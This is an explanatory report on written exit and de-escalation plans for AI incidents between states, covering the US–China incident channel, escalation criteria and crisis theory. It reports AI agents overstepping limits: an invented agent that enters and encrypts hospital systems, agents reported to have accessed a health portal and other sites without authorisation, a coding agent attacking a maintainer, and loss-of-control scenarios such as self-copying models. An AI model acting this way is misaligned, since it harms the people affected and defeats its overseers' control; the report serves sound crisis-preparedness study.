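# Exit and de-escalation plans written before an AI incident or crisis

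## What an exit plan for an AI incident contains

An exit plan is a written plan, made before the event, for stopping an incident or a conflict and settling what follows. It sets out which event will put it into effect, who will contact whom, what each side will do first, and what must be true before the matter counts as over. Most public preparation for AI failures aims to prevent them, whereas an exit plan is for use after prevention has failed. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists safety institutes that test models, company safety frameworks, compulsory incident reports and national risk registers, and describes the general approach as predicting a danger and then acting on the prediction. Whether an exit plan helps once an AI system has caused or sped up a confrontation between states is an open question, and the answer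 depends a good deal on the kind of plan.

### From incident to crisis

An AI incident here means an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm that its operators did not intend or authorise. The usual official definition, in the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* explains that events that could have caused harm but did not are "AI hazards". The definition used here excludes minor harms and deliberate attacks but includes near misses, because they can also alarm a foreign government.

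An exit plan that starts only once somebody has proved that an incident was an accident will start too late, because a government may not know at first whether it faces an accident or an attack. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for deciding which AI incidents need international attention. The scheme leaves out the actor's intent because responders can rarely determine it when they first sort an incident. Gomez and colleagues point out that the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks also apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

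An AI crisis is a confrontation between states, set off or sped up by AI systems, that could lead to the use of force. *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2007) defines a foreign policy crisis as a situation in which a state's top leaders perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond, and a high probability of military hostilities. *Near crises in world politics* (Iakhnis and James, 2019) calls a case a "near crisis" if it has the threat and the time limit but not the expectation of hostilities. Between December 1918 and the end of 2015, it counts 86 near crises that never went further and 476 full international crises.

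All three conditions are perceptions. An AI incident that shuts down a power grid abroad creates the threat and the time limit at once, and it becomes a crisis when leaders start to think that force may follow, which can happen without further damage. One state may believe it is in a crisis while its adversary does not. The International Crisis Behavior Project, the dataset behind these definitions, calls this a "one-sided crisis", and researchers counted 109 of them between 1918 and 1994. AI incidents look likely to produce more, because the government of the country where the system runs may see a company's technical failure while the government of the country that suffers the harm sees an assault.

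### The parts of a plan

A complete exit plan has seven parts.

- The trigger is the observable event that puts the plan into effect, so that nobody has to win an argument about whether to begin.
- The holding action is a first step that stops things getting worse while people establish the facts.
- Contact means named officials on each side, a line they both know, and a way for each to prove who is speaking.
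- Fact-finding rules settle who may examine which records and machines, and how soon.
- The negotiation steps fix the order of business and who has authority to agree to what.
- The termination condition is what must be true for the incident or conflict to count as over.
- The resumption condition is what somebody must show before a halted activity restarts, wholly or in steps.

The trigger is the hardest part of an exit plan to write well. Gomez and colleagues applied their scheme to ten AI incidents, compared it with existing law, and found several ways triggers fail. Some triggers require harm to have already happened. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models, the theft of a model's weights (its learned numbers) counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The developer can see the theft but usually can't see what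 the thieves do next. Gomez and colleagues argue for triggers that don't require confirmed harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible damage is likely, and no single party can see both the cause and the consequence. Health officials already work this way with smallpox, where a government must notify the WHO of even one case.

A plan can also fail because nobody can test its trigger. The EU's AI Act counts infringements of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights as serious incidents. Anyone using that as a trigger would first have to list the obligations, define what infringes each one, and find signs of infringement in a developer's data. The EU's rules on computer failures in finance use quantities that a duty officer can check, such as more than 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption. Even a checkable trigger depends on the first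 person who sees the event reporting it, and for most AI incidents that person works for the developer, which has little institutional incentive to report.

Even if the trigger is clear and the developer reports the incident, governments may disagree over whether the event met the threshold, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that such disagreement can block joint action. They advise settling beforehand who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise. They use the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers, and ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and which legal powers would be used to stop it. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay by a humanitarian emergency worker, adds the question of who decides that an incident has become an international emergency.

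An exit plan that lacks one of its seven parts may lose much more than a seventh of its value. In a pilot exercise, Mengesha and colleagues rated which government capabilities each of a set of imagined AI emergencies would require. Some scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of the 12. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and treats its numbers as illustrations. But it is easy to believe that the parts of a plan depend on one another, since a company that shuts down its system without contacting anybody may look as if it is hiding something.

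*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges that AI-generated disinformation is somewhat likely to damage the communication on which de-escalation depends, though AI tools for early warning could offset or even reverse the effect. This is a forecast, but it is still a good reason to agree, before an incident, on how to authenticate messages.

The crisis dataset counts an international crisis as over only when the last state involved stops perceiving all three conditions, so one government cannot end it by announcement. Iakhnis and James could not fix exact dates for some near crises, and in one, over the killing of two Albanian soldiers, the tension faded without anyone ending it. That may be enough for a border quarrel, but it works less well when a company has switched off an AI system and nobody has the authority to say when it may switch the system on again.

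### Three strengths of commitment

Two plans with the same seven parts can bind their owners very differently.

The weakest kind is an internal plan, which one side writes for itself and may ignore. One example is China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, which, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), lists AI security incidents as potential emergencies alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes much more detailed plans for a US-led project to build very powerful AI. They would cover a pause in training because of imminent catastrophic risk and a threat of war from a nuclear-armed adversary, and would be as detailed as the old American plan for nuclear war. An internal plan can save officials hours, but it gives the other side nothing to rely on, particularly if the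 other side has never seen it. The "if-then commitments" of AI developers, which are promises to take a given safety measure once a model reaches a given capability, are also internal plans, at least while no outsider can verify or enforce them. Mengesha and colleagues note that commercial pressure tends to override voluntary restraint.

A procedure agreed with the other side is a stronger commitment. Each government then knows what to expect and can read a departure from the procedure as a signal. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, recommends drafting "off-the-shelf" treaties and agreements that can lie dormant until a crisis, so that leaders need not negotiate from scratch. An incident channel, such as the one between the United States and China, is a standing line by which one government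 warns another of a serious incident, but it lacks most parts of an agreed procedure.

The strongest kind of exit provision is an automatic stop, a rule that halts activity when a threshold is crossed. Stock exchanges use such rules to halt trading after a steep fall in prices. The rule applies without a fresh decision, so nobody has to find the courage to order a halt. However, it also halts activity when the threshold turns out to be a poor guide to whether stopping is necessary, and the other side still has to believe that nobody has secretly disabled it.

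### Why fighting stops

How much an exit plan can achieve depends on what keeps people in a conflict. In the standard theory, war is a failed bargain. War destroys things, so for any outcome fighting might produce, there should be a settlement that leaves both sides better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops rational leaders from finding it.

The following example takes its form from Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Two states dispute territory worth 100. State A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the winner would take everything, but fighting would destroy a fifth of the value. A can therefore expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 from war, and B can expect 0.4 × 80 = 32. Any peaceful division that gives A more than 48 and less than 68 is better for both than fighting. Fearon finds two main reasons why states fight anyway.

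The information problem is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has a motive to misrepresent them. If B's leaders think that A would win with probability 0.4, they may offer 40, and A will refuse. A can say that it is stronger than B thinks, but a weak A would say the same, so talk alone may not settle the matter. Fighting settles it by showing each side how strong the other is, so that their expectations converge and they can see which deals both would accept.

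The commitment problem can prevent a settlement even when both sides know everything, because a party cannot be trusted to keep the agreement once its interests or power change. Suppose that A's chance of victory will rise to 0.9 within a year. A could then expect 72 from war, so any deal that satisfied it would leave B with at most 28, less than the 32 B expects from fighting now. A may sincerely promise not to use its coming advantage, but no court can enforce that promise, and B's leaders may prefer to fight today if they care enough about the years ahead. Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several apparently different paths to war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to the period before one state develops AI far beyond human ability, and considers the commitment problem the more serious of the two.

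Mistaken expectations and commitment problems seem to produce different kinds of war. Weisiger (2013), in *Logics of War*, reports that the median war between states lasts about four months, while the tenth of wars that are both long and intense account for 86 percent of battle deaths over two centuries. He argues that fighting corrects mistaken expectations, while commitment problems produce the long and deadly wars. Reiter (2009), in *How Wars End*, examines the same two problems. Total victory removes the commitment problem because a defeated and occupied enemy cannot break the deal, but Reiter observes that deterrence is sometimes a much less demanding way to live with an enemy one mistrusts.

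The theory does not explain every case. More information does not always bring peace. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939, whose leaders became more willing to fight as they learned what Hitler wanted. Fearon concedes in *Fighting rather than Bargaining* that in many wars neither side makes a serious offer for long periods, which is hard to explain if war is a kind of negotiation.

A plan written beforehand can mainly ease the information problem, and only part of it. Governments will not write down their true strength or how much they would sacrifice, but they can agree in calm times to exchange evidence about an incident in a form that is hard to fake. Such evidence matters because one side may know whether the incident was deliberate, but would deny that it was in either case. A written promise does little for the commitment problem, because the doubt is whether anyone will keep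 promises. Monitoring or an automatic stop does somewhat more. Monitoring makes a breach visible, and an automatic stop means that a breach takes deliberate effort, but neither changes the incentives of a state that expects to be much weaker next year.

### An invented example: the first 24 hours

In this invented case, a company in state A runs an AI agent, a program that carries out computer tasks by itself, to find faults in its clients' billing software. One night the agent comes across a password belonging to a supplier in state B. Without being told to, it enters the system where 31 hospitals keep their records, classifies what it finds as a data leak, and encrypts everything.

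In the first version, there is no plan. By hour 2, doctors in B are working on paper and ambulances are driving to hospitals farther away. At hour 3, an engineer at the company notices strange traffic and tells her manager. The manager calls the lawyers, who advise silence until they know more. At hour 5, B's cyber agency traces the intrusion to a data centre in A. B's foreign minister calls A's ambassador, who has heard nothing and denies any involvement. At hour 8, the company panics, shuts down the agent and wipes its machines. This ends the intrusion but also destroys the record of how it began.

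By hour 12, two patients have died and a fake recording of one of A's generals boasting about it is spreading online. B's cabinet has a traced source, a false denial and wiped machines, all of which fit an attack. A's ministers think a company has had an accident, so only B sees a crisis until hour 18, when A's intelligence service notices B preparing a cyberattack on the data centre. B's cabinet still can't tell whether the incident was an accident or an attack when it votes at hour 24 on whether to strike.

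Now suppose that the two governments agreed on a procedure a year earlier, and that A's law binds the company to it.

- Hour 3, trigger. An agent operating outside its permitted systems in a foreign country is enough, with no proof of harm or intent. The engineer must report it to her government within the hour. The decision to stay silent is no longer the lawyers' to make.
- Hour 4, holding action. The company cuts the agent's network access and keeps its machines intact instead of wiping them. When B's government gets the report, it begins an agreed 48 hours in which it defends its own networks but does not retaliate, so it does not prepare a strike at hour 18.
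- Hour 5, contact. A's duty officer calls his counterpart in B and gives a code that they exchanged in advance. He says that an agent from A is probably responsible and that he does not know whether anybody directed it. That replaces the ambassador's denial, and B's officials now have somebody to ask about the recording.
- Hours 6 to 16, fact-finding. Engineers from B read the agent's logs beside the company's own staff and recover the encryption key. Each day the company has lodged a digital fingerprint of its logs with a third country, so later alterations would show. B's ministers can now choose between explanations on evidence, where before they had to infer intent from A's behaviour.
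- Hour 18, negotiation. The agreed order is patients first, then costs, then blame. B's government can accept technical help without first deciding whether to demand an apology.
- Hour 24, termination and resumption. Neither condition holds yet. The incident ends when all 31 hospitals have run normally for seven days and both governments confirm that no copy of the agent is still active. The company may restart the agent only after outside testers show that it will not use passwords it happens to find. Without those rules, a manager could have restarted it the next morning.

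B's head of government must still decide whether to believe the evidence, the one decision that nobody could have made a year earlier. The logs contain no order from A's government, but they would also contain none if an intelligence officer in A had planted the password where the agent was bound to find it.

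## What has been written down so far for AI incidents

The most prominent written arrangement for AI incidents between rival states is the one the United States and China announced in September 2026. The two countries promised to hold a dialogue about AI and to set up an incident channel, but the arrangement lacks most of the seven parts of an exit plan. Researchers have drafted pieces that could fill some of the gaps.

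### What Washington and Beijing agreed

*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) traces the idea of an emergency line for AI to a 2023 meeting near San Francisco, where Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed to favour one. American officials pursued the idea at talks with a Chinese delegation in Switzerland in 2024. Attendees say the delegation dismissed the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned the conversation to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. In November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Talk of an emergency line revived in May 2026, after officials in both capitals were alarmed by the ability of Mythos, a model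 from the US company Anthropic, to break into computer systems.

On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met a Chinese team led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and at the end each government published its own list of results.

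China's list, which the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone posted as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), has three sentences on AI. The two sides will establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November 2026, and set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American list, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), also includes the channel, as The Korea Times reports in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). It also records an agreement to use the term "super intelligence", which does not appear in China's list. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis*, an essay for the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, that the summit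 ended without a formal AI agreement. That seems right, since neither government has publicly defined an AI incident or accepted a duty to report one within a given time.

Bessent described the plans more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He did not expect their interests or approaches always to coincide.

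Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Korea Times had taken the "next exchange" to mean this meeting, and it is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue. Global Times, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's account of his interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention the incident channel. The Brazilian magazine Veja, in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, reported on the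 day of the summit that officials still had to define the details of the channel.

The dispute that derailed the talks in 2024 also continues. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected.

### Threshold, staff and what follows an alert

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that the threshold for sending an alert was unclear and that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

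People who follow the talks have different thresholds in mind. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing the hospital to close. In September, Bessent spoke of a threat to national security.

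If an American company's AI agent entered a Chinese provincial tax database, read some files and left, Washington would send an alert under Triolo's threshold. Under Chan's it probably would not, since nobody would have suffered serious harm. Under Bessent's, it would depend on which country's security officials made the decision. Without an alert, Chinese investigators might find the intrusion a month later, trace it to the United States, and wonder why nobody had told them.

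A low threshold also has a drawback. If agents often enter systems they should not be in, the channel could carry so many alerts that nobody treats one as urgent. The two governments could limit this by sending routine cases to technical staff and only the gravest to political leaders. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should reach both leaders quickly. With cases divided this way, a low threshold looks better than a high one, because a needless alert takes up only a little of a few officials' time, while a missing one can look like concealment.

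Triolo thinks that a notification line between the American and Chinese governments would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps from existing AI safety institutions, and that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such a system, the American duty officer may know less about an American agent than the Chinese investigators do. Veja reports that Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI. The line would depend on duties that each government would have to impose at home, though the line itself need not be regulation of that kind.

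An official who sends an alert explaining how an agent broke into a network may also reveal a method that the other side's hackers could copy, or show how capable an unreleased model is. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the two sides protect such information. They could agree in advance that the first alert need only include the affected system, the time of access and whether the agent is still running, with the method left for later.

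The steps after an alert are missing. A duty officer in Beijing who receives one has no agreed right to ask for the agent's logs. He does not know whether the company must stop the agent, or how long his own government should wait before responding. In the invented hospital case, the first call would still help, because it would replace a false denial with an admission. But during the emergency, negotiators would have to work out the 48 hours without retaliation, the joint reading of the logs and the conditions for restarting the agent.

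Kelly and colleagues emphasize that Washington and Beijing should form a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Without it, an official may have only an hour to judge an alarming message from a counterpart she has never dealt with. If the two have spent a year exchanging routine reports about minor incidents, she can compare the message with those reports, and she knows what her counterpart normally leaves out.

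Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* suggests that these talks could be "parallel" discussions, an idea it takes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each side would describe its own risks, tests and remedies, and neither would make its own safety measures conditional on what the other does. The two sides would give regular updates and perhaps promise to contact each other between them if something urgent happened. Such talks would avoid much of the suspicion that Sullivan described, because nobody would be asking China to give anything up. But a holding action often has to be conditional. China's leaders would be more willing to hold off retaliating if the American company had to cut off its agent at the same time, and the two sides cannot settle that by describing their best practices to each other.

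Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. If he is right, regular working-level contact is the realistic aim for now, and the rest of a plan will have to wait or come from elsewhere.

### Eight tests for an incident

The most detailed public proposal for a threshold is the scheme that Gomez and colleagues checked against the law as it stood in April 2026. An official takes an incident through eight criteria in order:

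1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does existing law put the subject out of bounds, as it often does for military systems?
3. Did a model assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did somebody take a model's weights, or did the developer lose control of the system?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, the official assesses them together.
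5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 ("severe") or level 5 ("catastrophic")?
6. Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country have further effects in others?
8. Was this a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The answers lead to one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate internationally. "Alert" means they should share information or offer support. "Discard" means no international response is needed.

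Meeting the third criterion is enough to trigger escalation, even if nobody has confirmed any harm. Gomez and colleagues took this rule from the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, whose always-notify list includes smallpox, SARS and new influenzas that infect people. The list works because a doctor who has diagnosed smallpox does not have to estimate how bad the outbreak will become. "Loss of control" is much harder to diagnose, and two engineers looking at the same agent could easily disagree about it.

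The fourth criterion comes from European financial regulation, which requires firms to count computer failures with the same root cause together. It would suit AI agents well, since forty agents entering outside websites in a month for the same reason may be a serious matter even if each entry is minor. For harms that never stop, Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal change in their rate, which could also work for intrusions by agents.

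Gomez and colleagues applied their scheme to ten incidents and classed five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. This was a desk exercise, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. Some of the results also look uncertain. Gomez and colleagues report that two cases, one about sexualised deepfakes and one about psychological harm to chatbot users, escalated on severity once they had grouped the individual events, but that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm on their numerical scale.

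Two other results matter more for an international crisis. Gomez and colleagues discard the case of military AI systems that reportedly selected targets for Israeli forces, because they follow the exclusions in existing law, and many such laws leave out military uses. Their scheme would therefore exclude a malfunctioning military system, though few incidents are more likely to start a confrontation between states. They also escalate a case in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. The severity of the case justifies this, but an American official who escalated it through the US–China channel would be reporting the attack to the government she suspected of sponsoring it.

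### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how the scheme might work in practice. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. VOA describes this as a breach of a government health data portal. OpenAI discovered it in August, and the Australian government was not told until 10 September.

The first two criteria are easy. An AI agent caused the breach, and no military exclusion applies.

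Disagreement would start with the third. On one reading, a company that takes at least a month to notice where its agent has been was not controlling it in any ordinary sense, so the incident escalates at once. But Gomez and colleagues seem to require more than that for escalation. In one of their ten cases, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. They classified the case as loss of control but gave it only an alert.

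If the third criterion is not decisive, the assessor turns to the fourth, which covers related incidents. In July OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Veja reports that OpenAI's agents also entered several US government sites. If these intrusions had the same root cause, an assessor in August should have considered them together, which would make them look more severe.

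It is doubtful that they would reach level 4. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at level 2 or 3 for a platform that had exposed about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million login tokens. Access to a health portal without serious misuse of the data would probably score about the same. Containment needed little international coordination because OpenAI could stop its own agent without help from another government, although only Australian officials could check their side of the system. However, the breach exposes a weakness that could affect any government with a website, which makes it at least an alert under the eighth criterion.

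An alert seems about right for Australia, a close American ally. The same access to a Chinese health portal would also lead to an alert, because the criteria cover causes, harm and spread, but not whether the affected government is likely to mistake the incident for an attack. In an AI crisis, that is perhaps the most important consideration. The designers of a US–China threshold could add it as a ninth criterion, so that an agent's unauthorized entry into the other government's systems always led to an alert, however little harm it did.

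No threshold would have helped in June, when nobody had noticed the access. The Australian government learned of it 72 to 101 days after the agent got in, depending on when in June that happened, and 10 to 40 of those days came after OpenAI's discovery. Gomez and colleagues explain that triggers depend on definitions, and that definitions are useless unless somebody holds the data. A better threshold backed by a legal duty to report could have removed most of the delay after OpenAI's discovery, but shortening the delay before it required better monitoring inside the company.

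California law might not have covered the case either. Some of SB 53's thresholds require more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Gomez and colleagues found only one trigger that applies without confirmed harm, which is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls. An agent that uses access left unsecured has not necessarily deceived anyone.

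### Plans for losing control

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a report by the American research organisation RAND, covers the earlier stages of an incident. Loss of control here means that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. The report divides preparation into detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation, and identifies gaps in all three. Developers and governments do not share a clear account of what loss of control would look like, so they struggle to agree on warning signs or on when a company should call the authorities.

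The Australian case fits this division closely. Detection took weeks at best, and escalation took up to 40 days more. Containment was probably easier, because the company that owned the agent wanted to stop it. An agent that had copied itself to rented computers in several countries would be harder to contain. Officials would have to find every copy and persuade several governments to act at about the same time, and one copy left running could undo the work.

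*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a US-led state project with crisis plans as detailed as those for nuclear war. Engineers could reach the government more directly because the government would own the project, and there would be no company lawyer to advise silence. A general could order a halt to training without first working out which law applied.

The arrangement would make it harder to convince a foreign government that an incident was an accident. If a private company's agent breaks into a foreign ministry, the company's government can plausibly call it a commercial accident, but a foreign government would have good reason to suspect that an agent from a secret state project was acting on orders. The project's officials would therefore need a way to show that nobody ordered the break-in, which an internal plan does not provide.

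The comparison with nuclear war plans is also a reason for caution. The American plan that took effect in 1961 was extremely detailed, but it left President Kennedy with little choice beyond a huge attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies together. An AI crisis plan could have the same defect if it set out one response in great detail and that response turned out to be wrong. For example, the plan for a threat of war might call for moving the model's weights to a hardened site. An adversary who saw the trucks could take this as preparation for an attack, so a usable plan would include whom to notify before they left.

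### Autonomous weapons and sabotage

Military systems need their own procedure because the eight criteria leave them out. *AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021) proposes one, an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modeled on the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. It would reduce the risk that autonomous vehicles accidentally escalate a dispute, and make it clearer how much human intention is behind a vehicle's actions.

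For example, when a crewed patrol boat turns sharply towards a frigate, the frigate's captain can radio the other captain and ask what he is doing. If the boat has no crew, he can't do this, and the turn could result from an order from headquarters, a programmed tactic or a faulty sensor. Rules for keeping a distance would give the captain a standard for judging the turn, and he could ask a contact ashore to explain it. Horowitz and Scharre also suggest that states could declare some areas off limits to autonomous systems, which would prevent some of these encounters.

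An agreement of this kind covers triggers, contact and perhaps a first holding action, such as withdrawing the vehicle. It would be less useful against software, because a captain cannot see an agent inside his network the way he can see an approaching boat. The two militaries could most naturally negotiate it as part of the memorandum on crisis communication and prevention that, according to the Chinese list, they intend to conclude as soon as possible.

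The understanding Bessent announced after Shenzhen could make such incidents harder to explain. He said no major military operation should be launched without a human involved. This is a good rule for preventing accidents. But suppose both sides have publicly accepted it and an American drone then sinks a Chinese vessel because of a software fault. Washington may be admitting it broke the rule if it says nobody ordered the attack, and China will assume somebody did if it believes the rule was in force. The two governments therefore need to write down what each will do and show when a system acts without permission, even though both have promised this will never happen.

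Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang took a much more confrontational approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", a form of deterrence in which states would hold back from aggressive bids for AI dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training of a model and, if that failed, move on to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres.

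The paper proposes several ways to keep such a conflict limited. States would make the steps of escalation clear to one another, so that nobody misreads a small act of sabotage as the start of a war. They would also build data centres away from cities, and inspections would play a role. These measures could slow escalation, but they are not an exit plan.

The termination condition is missing. Suppose that state A secretly disables the cooling system of a data centre in state B, and B's engineers repair it in six weeks. A's leaders want to know whether B has abandoned its project or moved it, and B's leaders want to know whether A still has access to their systems. Without an agreed answer to either question, A has reason to keep its malicious software in place, and B has reason to build the next data centre underground. Each precaution makes the other side more suspicious, and the sabotage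 can continue long after the original project has ended.

An exit plan for this case would have to specify what B must show about its computers, what A must remove from B's networks, who goes first, and what kind of training B may resume. Inspections could help with the first item, but B would be admitting inspectors from a state that had just attacked it. The commitment problem is severe here because A cannot prove that it has removed all of its hidden software, and B cannot prove that it has no second site.

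Deterrence by sabotage could also make ordinary accidents more dangerous. Training runs fail because of bad hardware and faulty code. If B's leaders expect sabotage, they may suspect A whenever a large run fails and retaliate before their engineers have found the cause. They could use an incident channel to ask A whether it was responsible, but A would deny it either way. B would do better to write a rule in advance that nobody retaliates until the engineers have investigated the failure.

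## The arguments for and against settling the ending in advance

People argued about planned endings long before AI, mostly over American wars. In his 1971 book *Every War Must End*, the strategist Fred Iklé complained that governments plan their campaigns carefully but neglect how to stop fighting. In Arms Control Wonk's *Every War Must End* (2013), the arms control specialist Michael Krepon presents the book's main conclusion as a duty for leaders who go to war, or make decisions that could lead to war, to have military and diplomatic strategies for ending it on good terms. That duty would cover ministers deciding how to respond to an intrusion by a foreign AI agent, even if none of them thinks the decision is about war.

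In the preface to a revised edition, Iklé told American leaders not to send forces into combat without a clear strategy for defeating or expelling the enemy, not to send them merely to show resolve, and not to start a war to punish an enemy by destroying things its forces can do without. A retaliatory cyberattack on the data centre where a stray agent had been running could easily break all three rules.

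American military doctrine has an official version of Iklé's idea. Planners write "termination criteria", the standards an operation must meet before it can end, and the president or the defence secretary approves them. These serve the same purpose as the termination condition in an exit plan. Miller (2020) notes in *Withdrawal Deadlines in War* that the doctrine generally has forces leave once they complete their mission and prescribes no dates. Micciche (2024), a US Army strategist, wants officials to check the state of a war against its termination criteria continually, because both anger and success tempt states to fight on. Athens, for example, had achieved its political aims by 425 BC, but it rejected several Spartan peace offers and eventually lost the war.

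The case for writing the ending down beforehand rests on four premises:

1. Governments left to themselves plan how to fight and neglect how to stop.
2. People judge an ending better before a crisis than during it.
3. People can describe the ending in advance well enough for others to act on it.
4. A plan that others know about makes them behave better, or at least no worse.

If all four are true, an exit plan should improve the outcome. Critics have disputed each one, more successfully for some kinds of plan than for others.

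### Whether neglect is a mistake

Tierney (2014), in *Mastering the Endgame of War*, collects examples of leaders who neglected how a war would end, from Japan in 1941 to Iraq in 2003. In the Iraq case, General Anthony Zinni, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, ran a war game in 1999 called Desert Crossing about what would follow the fall of Saddam Hussein. It predicted that rival forces would compete for power and that the country would fragment along religious and ethnic lines. When war was approaching a few years later, Zinni, by then retired, telephoned his old headquarters to recommend the exercise and was told they had never heard of it. President Bush had his first major briefing on post-war Iraq in January 2003, about two months before the invasion.

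War games can make the neglect worse. Huba Wass de Czege, a retired general who took part in American games in 2002, observed that the games end once the American side thinks victory is inevitable, even though the enemy may not. In Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise the same year, the officer playing the enemy destroyed 16 US warships. The organisers suspended the game, restored the fleet and changed the rules so that the United States would win.

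But it may be sensible not to plan the ending. Nobody can foresee how a war will go, and planners who work on its last stage have less time for the opening, which they can predict better. David Kampf argued in War on the Rocks in 2019 that it is "unwise and unrealistic" to focus on an exit strategy before intervening. Tierney replies that armies are too large and unwieldy to improvise an ending. The US military took years to adapt to the Iraqi insurgency, although several government agencies had warned how hard it would be to run the country. He adds that if nobody could predict anything about the outcome of wars, it would be irrational to start one.

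This is a good reply about where officials should spend their time, but it doesn't show that a plan would have helped. In early March 2003, the Bush administration settled on a written policy for governing Iraq through an interim authority that would give Iraqis some sovereignty at once. On 6 May the new envoy, L. Paul Bremer, had lunch with Bush and came away with broad discretion. He promptly dropped the policy and ruled by decree. An AI exit plan that one ministry writes for itself could be neglected, as Desert Crossing was, or dropped by a new appointee, as the interim authority was.

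### Judgement before and during a crisis

Tierney's case for planning early draws on the Rubicon model, a psychological theory that people weigh their options fairly objectively until they decide, then defend their choice and stop asking how it might fail. Tierney expects governments to change in the same way once war looks imminent. He notes that the 1998 American plan for invading Iraq called for 400,000 troops, and that planners cut the force dramatically in 2002. This is weak evidence, because a new defence secretary who favoured small, fast operations had taken office in between.

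He also uses construal level theory, which holds that people judge near tasks by whether they are feasible and distant ones by whether they are desirable. This is a problem for early planning, because officials who write an AI exit plan years before any incident are thinking about a distant event and may assume too readily that the other side will open its machines on request.

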